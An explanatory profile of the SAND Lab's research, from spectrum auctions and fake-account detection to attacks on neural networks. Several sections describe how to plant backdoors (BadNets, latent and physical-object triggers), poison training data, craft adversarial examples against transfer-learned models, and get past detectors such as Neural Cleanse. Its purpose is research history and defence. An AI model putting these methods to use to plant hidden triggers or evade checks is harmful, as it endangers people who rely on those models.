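# Haitao Zheng and the SAND Lab: from networking research to the security of machine learning

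## What did Zheng, Zhao and their lab study before deep learning?

Haitao (Heather) Zheng and Ben Y. Zhao are computer scientists at the University of Chicago. They direct the SAND Lab, which works mainly on the security of machine learning. It studies how attackers can fool or corrupt trained models, and how people can keep models from learning from their photographs and artwork. Zheng and Zhao founded the lab at UC Santa Barbara, where its name stood for Systems, Algorithms, Networks and Data, according to *UChicago computer science faculty bring in new expertise*, the University of Chicago's 2017 announcement of their arrival. At Santa Barbara the lab studied radio networks, data centres and social media, and much of that work already dealt with cheating.

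Zheng trained as an electrical engineer. Her CV lists a degree from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1995 and a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1999. Her papers from those years are about sending images and video over noisy lines and radio links. She then spent four and a half years at Bell Labs in New Jersey and about a year and a half leading a wireless project at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. She joined UC Santa Barbara in August 2005 and became a full professor in 2013. Zhao's background was in distributed systems. For his Berkeley doctorate, completed in 2004, he built Tapestry, a distributed hash table, which lets many computers store and find data without a central index. The University of Chicago's biography of him describes his interests since then as "meandering" and lists peer-to-peer networks, open spectrum, social networks and user behaviour among them. By 2006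 the two were publishing together on how to divide radio channels fairly.

### Sharing the airwaves

Governments have traditionally given each band of radio frequencies to one holder for years at a time. Many holders leave their bands idle most of the time, while newcomers cannot get one. Dynamic spectrum access lets radios find and use these idle frequencies. A radio that can do this, called a "cognitive radio", senses which channels are free, moves onto one and leaves it when a user with priority appears. *MIT Technology Review* included Zheng's work on such radios in its ten emerging technologies of 2006, according to her TEDxChicago speaker page.

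The hard part is deciding who gets which channel, because transmitters can share a frequency only if they are far enough apart not to interfere with each other. Zheng tried several approaches, including bargaining between neighbouring devices and a market. *eBay in the Sky* (Zhou, Gandhi and colleagues, 2008), which Zheng co-authored, presents an auction for short, local leases among many small bidders. The US regulator's auctions, by contrast, sell national licences and take months or years.

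They wanted the auction to be strategy-proof. A bidder who values a channel at *v* and wins it at price *p* gains *v* − *p*, and a bidder who loses gains nothing. In a strategy-proof auction, no other bid ever gains a bidder more than an honest bid of *v*, so small players don't need to guess what their rivals will do. When a single item is for sale, the classic solution is to sell it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. This rule is no longer strategy-proof when bidders far apart can share the same channel.

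An example with four bidders shows why. A, B, C and D stand in a row, each interferes only with its immediate neighbours, and there are two channels for sale. A channel is worth 5 to A, 4 to B, 1 to C and 2 to D. The obvious adaptation of the classic rule serves bidders from the highest bid down, gives each the lowest-numbered channel that no neighbour has taken, and charges each winner the highest bid among its neighbours who got no channel. If everyone bids honestly, A and D get channel 1, B gets channel 2, and C gets nothing because its neighbours hold both channels. If C lies and bids 3, it is served before D and takes channel 1, and D takes channel 2. Every bidder now has a channel, so no one pays anything, and C has gained a channel worth 1 to it by lying.

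VERITAS, the auction that Zhou and colleagues proposed, keeps the order of service but changes the price. To price a winner, the auctioneer removes that winner from the list, runs the allocation again, and finds the neighbour whose turn uses up the last channel the winner could have had. The winner pays that neighbour's bid. Without C, A gets channel 1, B gets channel 2 and D gets channel 1. D's turn leaves no channel for C, so C must pay D's bid of 2 for a channel worth 1 to it, and would have done better to bid truthfully. Bidding too low doesn't help either, because a winner's price depends only on other people's bids. A lower bid only risks losing the channel.

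In general, raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser, so each bidder has a single threshold above which they win, and VERITAS charges winners that threshold. Finding the best allocation is computationally intractable with many bidders, so VERITAS uses a fast, greedy method that may not find it. In simulations, its allocations still used up to 200% more spectrum than those of simple extensions of older truthful auctions. The proof that VERITAS is truthful assumes that bidders do not collude. Zheng and Zhou studied collusion in a 2010 paper, and by 2012 Zheng and Zhao were working on "spectrum permits", a way to enforce the rules against radios that transmit without permission.

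The lab's other large wireless project was for data centres. Rewiring a data centre is slow and expensive, so engineers had proposed adding radio links at 60 GHz, a band that carries gigabits per second over short distances. At that frequency, any object larger than 2.5 millimetres can block the signal. In *Mirror Mirror on the Ceiling*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012) found that three antennas in the beam's path halved the data rate on a small testbed. When they bounced the beam off a metal plate and over the obstacles, they found no loss of signal from the reflection. They argued that with such plates on the ceiling, most or all pairs of server racks could connect in a single hop. Their evidence for a whole data centre came from simulation.

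### Fake accounts and fake cars

Alongside its radio work, the lab studied online platforms, including the question site Quora, the anonymous messaging app Whisper and the payment service Venmo. It soon found attackers in the data. Sybil accounts are fake identities, usually many controlled by a single attacker, that spread spam, fake reviews and political messages.

The standard defence against fake accounts, or Sybils, at the time relied on friendship links. Real users would presumably not befriend fakes, so fakes would have to befriend one another, and software could detect the resulting cluster. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* undercut that idea by showing that 650,000 Sybils on Renren, a large Chinese social network, did not form tight-knit communities. In *Social Turing Tests* (2013), a large user study with fake Facebook and Renren profiles, the lab also tested whether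 people could detect fakes better than software.

Fake accounts (Sybils) have more trouble hiding how they spend their time. *You Are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) compared the sequences of clicks recorded on Renren's servers and grouped similar ones together. The data covered 9,994 accounts that Renren had banned and 5,998 normal ones. The fuller journal version, *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), reports that friend requests made up 41% of Sybils' clicks and almost none of normal users', while 76% of normal users' clicks were for looking at photos. But both kinds of user shared content and sent messages at nearly the same rates, so a simple cap on posting would have caught few spammers. The detector needed only a small set of known good users to tell normal groups of click sequences from suspect ones. It wrongly flagged under 1%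 of normal users and missed under 4% of Sybils.

Renren and LinkedIn both tried the system on their own data. Zhao said in a 2015 university press release, *You are what you click*, that it had caught attacks "that we could not have predicted in advance". This is the developer's own assessment, but it is plausible because the method looks for groups that behave unlike normal users and needs no examples of a particular attack.

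Phone apps had a similar problem. Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, estimates traffic speeds from the positions that its users' phones report. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) worked out how the app communicates with its server and replaced the phone with a short script. One ordinary server could then simulate 1,000 cars, or "ghost riders", using 2% of its processor. On an empty Texas highway in the middle of the night, 1,000 ghost riders moving at 15 miles an hour made a traffic jam appear on the map within five minutes and kept it there throughout the hour-long test. The researchers scanned for real users before and during their experiments and stopped if any came near.

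The privacy attack was more worrying. Waze showed each user the icons of others nearby, up to 20 per request, and the server did not check whether the requester was actually in the area. Ghosts could follow one driver by sending repeated requests. In two tests against the researchers' own virtual car, the ghosts captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent on a drive through Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on a highway. The server also disclosed the exact second at which each user had opened their account, which let an attacker recognise the same person months later.

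As a defence, Wang and colleagues returned to the relationship graph, which had failed on Renren, but built it from physical meetings. The server asks one phone to broadcast a random string over WiFi, and a second phone proves it is close by reporting the string back. A ghost has no radio, so it can "meet" only other ghosts and the attacker's real phones. In a simulated network of 10,000 users, an attacker needed at least 500 real phones to hide 1,000 ghosts. As far as the paper reports, Waze did not adopt this scheme. Its April 2016 update stopped reporting the positions of people who were not driving and hid where trips began and ended. The researchers estimated that these changes cut the exposed location data about tenfold. The University of Chicago later described this as a collaboration with Waze and Google to repair the flaw. The paper's account is more cautious. A contact at Google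 passed the findings on, but Waze's documentation gave saving energy as the reason for the changes, and attackers could still track people while they drove.

### Attackers who adapt

In 2014 the lab took up the problem that people change their behavior when they learn a detector is watching them. *Man vs. Machine*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, studied crowdturfing, in which people are paid to post fake reviews and comments or to follow accounts. Tests meant to stop bots do not stop these workers, because they are real people. Two Chinese websites that brokered such jobs published records of who had done what. The researchers used these records to collect 20,416 campaigns aimed at Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, and 28,947 worker accounts that were still active.

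They used the accounts to build classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several labels, here "paid worker" or "normal user". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers fit a set of correctly labeled examples, and the researchers then test it on examples it has not seen. They described each account with 35 numbers, called features, such as its follower count, its posts per day, and how many of its posts came in quick bursts.

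The usual warning signs in a profile were of little use on their own, since more than three quarters of the workers' accounts had been active for at least a year. Habits were more revealing, as two thirds of workers had exchanged comments in both directions with at most one other person, and workers posted from phones far less than normal users did. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did best of the six types of classifier the team tried. They were about 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate on "professionals" with more than 100 jobs, who made up 8.9% of the workers and did 90% of the tasks.

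The researchers then simulated how workers could respond with an evasion attack, in which the classifier is already in use and the attacker changes only their own behaviour. Here, workers changed chosen features to match the values of a typical normal user. If they knew exactly which features to change, changing one was enough for 20% to 50% of workers to escape detection, depending on the classifier, and changing five was enough for 99%. Real workers would not know this. When they changed 15 features at random, fewer than 40% escaped, but when they changed the 15 on which they differed most from normal users, they escaped one type of classifier up to 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues concluded that practical attacks are much weaker than ideal ones, which is true on average but a little too reassuring given that last result.

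A poisoning attack comes earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data used to train the model. The job sites were in a good position to do this because the defenders' list of known workers came from the sites' own records. An administrator who added ordinary Weibo accounts to those records would train the classifier to treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious. When the training data had as many innocent accounts as real workers, the false alarm rate of random forests rose by more than 10 percentage points, while that of the most robust classifier rose by less than 5. Carefully chosen innocent accounts, such as those whose posts drew many comments, did more harm. Making all workers behave more like normal users raised error rates by about 4 points at most.

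Across these tests, models that fitted their data more tightly were easier for an attacker to disrupt. The specialised detector for professionals was the most accurate but also easier to evade. Wang and colleagues named random forests as the exception, though the poisoning result does not fit well with that. No real workers tried to beat the detectors, and the simulations treated every feature as independent and equally easy to change. That assumption is plainly wrong, since waiting between posts is much easier for a spammer than acquiring friends who comment.

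Both kinds of attack also apply to neural networks, the models behind deep learning. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photo, that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. This is a form of evasion, but the attacker changes pixels instead of posting habits. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger, a particular pattern or object, is present. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant it. The biggest difference is that Wang and colleagues chose their 35 features by hand, whereas a neural network computes its own. Its feature space consists of the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs, with similar inputs lying close together.

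## When and why did the lab turn to deep learning, and who did the work?

The lab published its first study of deep learning as a security problem in 2017, the year it moved to Chicago, and the subject made up most of its output about five years later. But Zhao writes in his University of Chicago department profile that he has worked mostly on the security and privacy of machine learning since 2016. An apparently older biography on the university's data science site gives the same year but adds mobile systems. That version fits the record better, because in 2016 he and Zheng published the attack on Waze, which is mobile security, and nothing about attacks on neural networks.

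### Dating the turn

The reasons they gave for moving to the University of Chicago had little to do with deep learning. In the computer science department's 2017 announcement, *New Computer Science Faculty Bring Expertise in Security, Big Data, Mobile Networking*, they said they wanted to work with experts in business, law and medicine. Zheng called data science "one of the key future research directions". The announcement covers their work on Waze, fake reviews, data centre radios and sensing with radio waves, but does not mention attacks on deep learning.

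Zhao gave a more direct explanation in a March 2019 episode of Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast. He said he had long "resisted the sort of lure of deep learning" because the field was overhyped and crowded. He then decided he could be useful by looking at the downsides that others missed in their excitement, and so "pop a couple of balloons". He also worried that companies and governments would deploy these systems before anyone knew how to test them properly. He was speaking with hindsight, but his account matches the lab's earlier approach to Waze, when it asked what an attacker could do with the app. Another reason was practical, as Yelp had released a large set of restaurant reviews, which Zhao said made the lab's first deep learning study possible.

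The change was gradual, as the table below shows. It counts Zheng's conference and workshop papers but not journal articles, preprints, posters or demonstrations. A paper counts as machine-learning security if it deals with attacks on trained models, fakes that models generate, or defences against either. The figures up to 2020 come from Zheng's CV, and the later ones come from her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, where she is listed as *Haitao Zheng 0001*.

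| Year | Papers | On machine-learning security |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | 0 |
| 2017 | 8 | 1 |
| 2018 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7 | 3 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |

The share rose from 4 of 25 papers in 2016–2019 to 5 of 12 in 2020–2021 and 12 of 14 in 2022–2025. Leaving out papers on generated fakes would remove one paper each from 2017, 2021 and 2024, which wouldn't change the trend much. The most recent figures are probably too low, because Wenxin Ding, a doctoral student in the lab, lists two more papers with Zheng about image generators. The bibliography has no conference papers from 2026.

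Conference papers also appear late. The lab posted one defence, Blacklight, as a preprint in 2020 and published it at a conference in 2022. Preprints are therefore a better guide to what the lab was working on at the time. Dblp lists three preprints for Zheng in 2018, none of them about machine-learning security. Three of the five from 2019 are on that subject, as are all three from 2020. By that measure, the lab had shifted its focus by about 2019.

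The S in SAND stood for Systems in 2017 but stands for Security on the university's current pages. The date of the change is unclear, but it probably came after the research had shifted, because an undated University of Chicago profile, *Heather Zheng*, still uses "Systems" while giving the security of deep learning as one of her two main interests. The older biography of Zhao already uses "Security". It was probably written before he was announced as an ACM Fellow in January 2022, because it calls him an ACM Distinguished Scientist.

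### A network that writes restaurant reviews

*Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath and colleagues, 2017) grew out of the lab's work on crowdturfing. In it, the team replaced paid workers with a neural network. Paid workers cost money and tend to post in bursts that detectors notice. Earlier research had put the price of a fake Yelp review at $1 to $10, and 20 posts that the team sampled from a forum averaged $19.60. A network needs no payment per review and can post at whatever pace looks natural.

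Yao and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. They trained it to predict the next character in 617,000 real five-star reviews, which took about 72 hours on a computer with one graphics card. To write a review, the trained network picks a character, feeds it back in to pick the next one, and repeats this until it produces an end-of-review marker.

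A setting called temperature controls how varied the text is. The network gives each possible next character a score *s* and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If "e" scores 2 and "a" scores 1, the network picks "e" about 2.7 times as often as "a" at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as often at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at 0.1. Low temperatures therefore produce dull, repetitive text (one sample contains the phrase "is always great" three times). Raising the temperature adds variety but also mistakes.

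The network's text was not tailored to the restaurant under review, so a second program replaced its food nouns with ones from existing reviews of that restaurant or similar ones. This changed at least one word in 98.4% of the reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models (2019)* describes a later attack that skips this step by starting from a whole review and discarding results with the wrong sentiment.

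Existing software did poorly against the fakes. The team trained a classifier on 77 features of language, using reviews that Yelp's own filter had marked as suspicious. It caught 58% of the reviews the network generated at temperature 1.0, but more than four in five of the reviews it flagged were real. A plagiarism checker set to pass 95% of real reviews also passed 96% of the network's.

The team then paid workers in the US to look for the fakes. Each of 600 surveys described a real restaurant and showed 20 reviews, zero to five of them written by the network. The team threw out six surveys because the workers had failed to flag reviews made of random characters. Workers did worst at a temperature of 0.7, where they flagged 16.2% of the network's reviews. Of all the reviews they flagged at that setting, 40.6% were the network's. Repetition seemed to bother them more than bad spelling. In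 a second round of 400 surveys, workers also rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real, on a scale of 1 to 5. The network's reviews averaged 3.15 and the real ones 3.28.

The study's figures show that readers flagged fake reviews more often than real ones, although Zhao said on Big Brains that users "couldn't tell the difference" and flagged both equally often. The network wrote about one in eight of the reviews, so about 12.5% of random flags would have been correct. Of the readers' flags, 40.6% were correct, which implies that they flagged about 16% of the fakes but only about 3% of the real reviews. Still, five in six fakes went unflagged, which is what matters to an attacker. The survey measured how useful readers found the reviews and did not test whether anyone would choose a different restaurant, so it doesn't establish Zhao's other claim, that readers found the fakes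 as persuasive as real reviews.

Yao and colleagues proposed a defence based on what the network fails to learn. A network of fixed size cannot store everything about the hundreds of millions of characters in its training text. The character sequences it produces therefore differ slightly from those in human writing, even when the grammar and vocabulary look right. The defender trains one network on known fakes and another on real reviews, then runs a suspicious review through both. For each character, the defender calculates log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the probability that the first network gave it and *Q* is the probability from the second. If the average is above zero, the network trained on fakes predicted the review better, and the defender marks it as fake.

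Trained on 120,000 examples of each kind, this detector caught over 97% of the fakes, and over 98% of what it flagged was fake. With only 1,000 of each, its F-score, which combines those two measures and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.80 at a temperature of 1.0. Requiring reviews to be at least 300 characters long raised that to 0.86, because longer text gives the detector more evidence. An attacker could respond by training a larger network, but doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered the detector's score by only 2.7% and raised the training time by 435%.

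That last argument assumes that most attackers can't afford to train a much larger network, but they can now use a large language model that someone else has trained. The detector also needs samples of the attacker's output. The team tested it on equal numbers of real and fake reviews, but fakes made up about 12% of their Yelp data, so a larger share of its alarms would be false on a real site. In 2019, Zhao said that no such defence was permanent, because the next model would learn whatever the detector was looking for.

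Yuanshun Yao, the study's first author, also led *Complexity vs. Performance* (2017), which measured commercial services that train machine-learning models for their customers. The table does not count it as security because it does not study attacks. Three of its authors, Yao, Bolun Wang and Bimal Viswanath, later developed the lab's 2018 attack on transfer learning with Zheng and Zhao.

### Wireless work after the turn

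Zheng and Zhao kept working on wireless devices, but more of this work was now about privacy. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2020) deals with eavesdroppers who use ordinary WiFi devices to sense people's movements. *Wearable Microphone Jamming*, from the same year, presents a bracelet that uses ultrasound to stop nearby microphones from picking up speech. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Later papers examine whether an attacker can work out from a video what someone is typing, and whether virtual reality protects people against this.

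Some of the work was still in networking. In 2019 Zheng and Zhao co-wrote a paper on safely updating a network's access rules, and in 2020 they helped edit the proceedings of HotNets, a networking workshop. Zheng's current University of Chicago profile still lists sensing and its effects on privacy as one of her three areas. The newest is copyright protection and the detection of fake content from generative AI.

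### Who carried the change

Several of the people who turned the lab to deep learning had first worked on other topics. Bolun Wang worked on the lab's studies of Whisper and Waze and led a 2016 study of a livestreaming service. He then led the work on the transfer-learning attack in 2018 and on Neural Cleanse, a method for finding and removing backdoors, in 2019. Yao's first papers with Zheng, in early 2017, were about wireless signals. He was second author of both the transfer-learning and Neural Cleanse papers, and led another paper on backdoors in 2019. Viswanath, the second author of the review study, also worked on the transfer-learning and Neural Cleanse papers. Gang Wang, who had led the Waze and crowdturfing studies, is not an author of any of Zheng's papers on attacks against deep learning.

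Shawn Shan became the most frequent lead author. His first paper with Zheng, in 2018, was about predicting behavior on the auction site DealDash. Between 2020 and 2024 he was first author of seven of the security papers in the table, including those on Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade, the lab's tools for protecting photographs and artwork. Emily Wenger led four of the papers between 2021 and 2023: two on backdoors that physical objects can trigger, one on fake voices, and one reviewing ways to resist facial recognition. Huiying Li worked on backdoors and the microphone jammer, and led the paper on Blacklight, which defends models against attacks that rely on repeated queries. Arjun Bhagoji co-wrote seven of the papers from 2021 to 2024, including two with Prateek Mittal on how well classifiers can withstand attack.

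Jenna Cryan worked on papers from both periods. She co-wrote the 2017 review study, led a 2020 study on detecting gender stereotypes in text, and was second author of the 2023 Glaze paper. Zhao's CV on the University of Chicago website lists her, Shan and Wenger as the three advisees who made the *Forbes* 30 Under 30 list for 2024.

Machine-learning security was already the lab's main subject when later students joined. Josephine Passananti has co-written its backdoor papers since a 2020 preprint and also worked on Nightshade. Ding began her doctorate in 2021, after two bachelor's degrees and a master's at Carnegie Mellon, and lists 2026 as its final year. She co-wrote the Nightshade paper and was a teaching assistant for the Chicago course Adversarial Machine Learning.

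Stanley Wu previously worked as a data scientist at the marketing company Klaviyo and, according to his University of Chicago profile, wants to find solutions for people affected by generative AI. Cathy Li used machine learning at Meta AI to attack encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to her university profile. Anna Ha, who is interested in protecting users from attacks, according to her university profile, led a 2024 paper on telling human art from AI-generated images. Ronik Bhaskar worked on Glaze before starting his doctorate. Zheng and Zhao jointly advise the doctoral students Ding, Wu, Li, Ha and Bhaskar.

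The group's most recent project returns to measuring a platform and looking for people who abuse it. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) studied mass-produced AI music on Spotify. They found that 93% of AI music gets few or no plays, and that its makers release large amounts across many genres in the hope of a hit. To test how easily such music gets onto streaming services, they generated tracks and released them through 11 independent distributors. The distributors had inconsistent rules on AI music and mostly did not enforce them, and current detectors were not accurate or robust enough to make up for this. Wu and colleagues expect the business to start covering its costs as generation gets cheaper, unless the music industry acts.

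## What did the lab find about backdoors and adversarial examples?

The lab's first attack on image classifiers, in 2018, targeted models built by transfer learning. In this method, developers download a public "teacher" model, keep most of its layers and train the rest on their own pictures to produce a "student". Most developers work this way because few companies can train a large classifier from scratch. Google's InceptionV3, for example, took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built a student that recognised 65 faces with 93% accuracy from only ten photos of each. The same network without the teacher's training did little better than guessing.

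The borrowed layers also make the student model vulnerable to attack. Each layer receives only the output of the one before it, so if two images produce the same numbers at the last borrowed layer, the student must give them the same label, however its owner trained the later layers. Because the teacher is public, an attacker can use it, without looking inside the student, to alter a photo of one person until the borrowed layers represent it much like a photo of another.

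Wang and colleagues tried this attack on four student models, using changes too small to notice by eye. Its success depended mostly on how much of the teacher model the student had kept.

| Student's task | Teacher's layers left unchanged | Attacks that produced the chosen label | Attacks that produced any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
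| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Retraining more layers is therefore safer, but it takes data that many developers don't have. With 50 photos per person instead of 90, retraining two more layers of the face model cut its accuracy to 19%, while the riskier method reached 98%.

The team then built student models by following the tutorials of three machine-learning services. The attack produced the chosen label 96.5% of the time on Google's model and 88.0% on PyTorch's. It reached 99.4% on Microsoft's, but only after the team switched away from the tutorial's default, which retrains every layer. Even full retraining didn't protect a PyTorch student (87.4%), probably because the training was short and made only small changes to the model. The team attacked no deployed systems and told Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publishing.

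Their best defence retrained the student model so that its internal values moved away from the teacher's. In face recognition, this cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen person from 92.6% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. But attacks meant to cause any wrong answer still succeeded 91% of the time. Later attacks needed even less information. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes one that works without knowing the student's labels and lowered a classifier's accuracy by over 40%, and *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* describes one that needs only the public model.

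### Neural Cleanse: looking for shortcuts

A downloaded model may also contain a deliberately planted backdoor. In the best-known method, BadNets, an attacker stamps a small trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to a label of the attacker's choice. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues made four such models, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The models gave at least 97% of stamped images the attacker's label, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. An owner who tested them on ordinary images would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

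Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes a model give every image the same label, which is a sign of a backdoor. Making a clean model classify every image as a stop sign normally takes a large change to each image, but if the model has a backdoor for stop signs, a change the size of the trigger is enough. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data.

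The method takes each label *y* in turn and searches for a small pattern that pushes every image to that label. The pattern has colours *Δ* and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it completely). Applying the pattern turns an image *x* into

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*

and the search looks for the *m* and *Δ* that minimise

ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + *λ* · |*m*|

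over the clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's prediction, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from *y*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight *λ* balances the two goals. The program adjusts it during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of images.

Each label now has a pattern size *s*. The next step is to find the median size and each label's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. A label's outlier score is

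|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its score is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large patterns because they only mean that a label is hard to reach.

Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits gives these invented sizes:

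| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern size | 61 | 52 | 70 | 12 | 66 | 48 | 59 | 75 | 55 | 64 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 8 | 10 | 48 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Outlier score | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The median size is 60 and the MAD is 7, so the divisor is about 10.4. Digit 3 scores 48 / 10.4, or 4.6, and no other digit comes near 2. The defender concludes that the model has a backdoor leading to "3", and the defender now has a rough copy of its trigger. With the mean and standard deviation, digit 3 would have scored only about 2.7, because its own tiny pattern increases the standard deviation, a problem that medians largely avoid.

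Wang and colleagues tested the scan on their four models and on two face recognisers that other researchers had infected with a different method, the Trojan Attack. All six scored above 3, and clean versions of the same models scored below 2. The scan also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a face model with 1,283 labels, which is unsurprising when the same cut-off applies to so many. That scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early cut the time to 1.3 hours.

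The defender can use the recovered pattern in several ways. A filter can reject images that activate the same neurons as the pattern. At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, it missed under 2% of triggered images on the lab's four models, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack models. The defender can also switch those neurons off. This worked on the lab's models, but on one of the Trojan Attack models the real trigger still succeeded 87% of the time after the team had switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer. In both Trojan Attack models, the recovered pattern was in a different place from the real trigger and less than a sixth of its size, so it was a poor guide to which neurons to switch off.

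Retraining was the most reliable repair. For most models, the team took a tenth of the training images, stamped the recovered pattern on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and retrained the model for one pass. The real trigger then worked at most 6.7% of the time, and accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 points. Retraining on clean images alone was enough for the Trojan Attack models but left the triggers in the other four models working more than 93% of the time.

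The method also had limits that its developers knew about. On a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, the scan failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. It also failed when more than eight labels had backdoors, because small patterns were then no longer unusual. The scan could also miss a trigger that worked only on images from one class. To catch such triggers, Wang and colleagues proposed scanning every pair of original and target labels, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. They tried this successfully on one small model.

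### Backdoors that the scan misses

In the same year, the lab described the latent backdoor, which is harder to detect (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Regula Sub-rosa*). A scan that checks every label can't find it because the model doesn't have the target label yet. The attacker hides it in a teacher model by linking the trigger to the internal features of a future target, such as a particular person's face, and then removes that person from the list of labels. The backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the teacher to build a student model that includes the person, and ordinary transfer learning then completes it.

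The attack worked on 96.6% to 100% of triggered images across four tasks. The student models' accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, except on faces, where it dropped from 97.4% to 91.8%. The attacker needed no access to the student's training data. Smartphone photos of American stop signs were enough to attack a traffic-sign student with 100% success. To cover the case where the attacker doesn't know who will be the next president, the team hid backdoors for nine politicians in one teacher model, and these still worked 60% of the time.

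Neural Cleanse cannot scan the teacher for this backdoor because the target label is missing. On an infected student, it recovered a pattern very unlike the real trigger. Yao and colleagues suspected that the scan failed because it works from the image to the final label, whereas the attack acts on a layer in between. The only practical defence of the four they tried was to retrain layers at least as early as the one that held the backdoor, which cut the attack's success rate to 0%. But the student's owner doesn't know which layer that is, and retraining many layers on little data lowers accuracy. The 2018 attack presented the same trade-off, and in both cases the danger comes from layers that the student's owner leaves unchanged.

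Most research at the time used triggers added to images by software, but an attacker who wants to fool a security camera would find it easier to wear something. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary objects and used them to train face recognisers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on one common network design when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, and how often Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor.

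| Trigger | Attack success | Infected models that Neural Cleanse flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 60% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | Not tested |

Earrings worked poorly as triggers because of where people wear them. Face recognition models rely mostly on the middle of the face, and when the team digitally moved the earrings there, the attack worked 99% of the time. When they edited sunglasses to sit off the face, the success rate dropped to 81%. Attackers may not need photos of people wearing the object, because models trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones.

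Three other defences did no better, each finding about half of the poisoned images or fewer. Wenger and colleagues think this is because models already have ways of representing real objects, so a bandana doesn't produce the odd internal activity that a block of random pixels does. The attack needs a lot of poisoned data (15% to 25% of the training set in the main tests), and ten volunteers is a small sample. But when the attacker could add pictures to only 10 of 75 classes, and only a quarter of those pictures were poisoned, five of the six remaining triggers still worked at least 85% of the time.

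Outside researchers soon found other gaps. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reported that Neural Cleanse caught triggers that worked on every image but missed those that worked only on images with one original label, a case its developers had warned about. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Neural Cleanse gave two infected models scores of 1.65 and 0.81, low enough to pass as clean. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, traced part of the problem to the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. A trigger can also alter the whole picture, for example by changing its visual style, which leaves no small patch to find.

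Neural Cleanse did no better against newer attacks. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), infected and clean models had nearly identical scores on two datasets, and on a third the infected model scored higher but stayed under the threshold. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (December 2024), the scan found no real trigger for any label. These results all come from researchers presenting new attacks, who had reason to choose ones that Neural Cleanse would miss, so they don't measure how often it would catch a typical backdoor. But they do show that a low score doesn't prove a model is clean. The perfect record of 2019 applies to small, fixed triggers like those attackers used then.

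### Honeypots for adversarial examples

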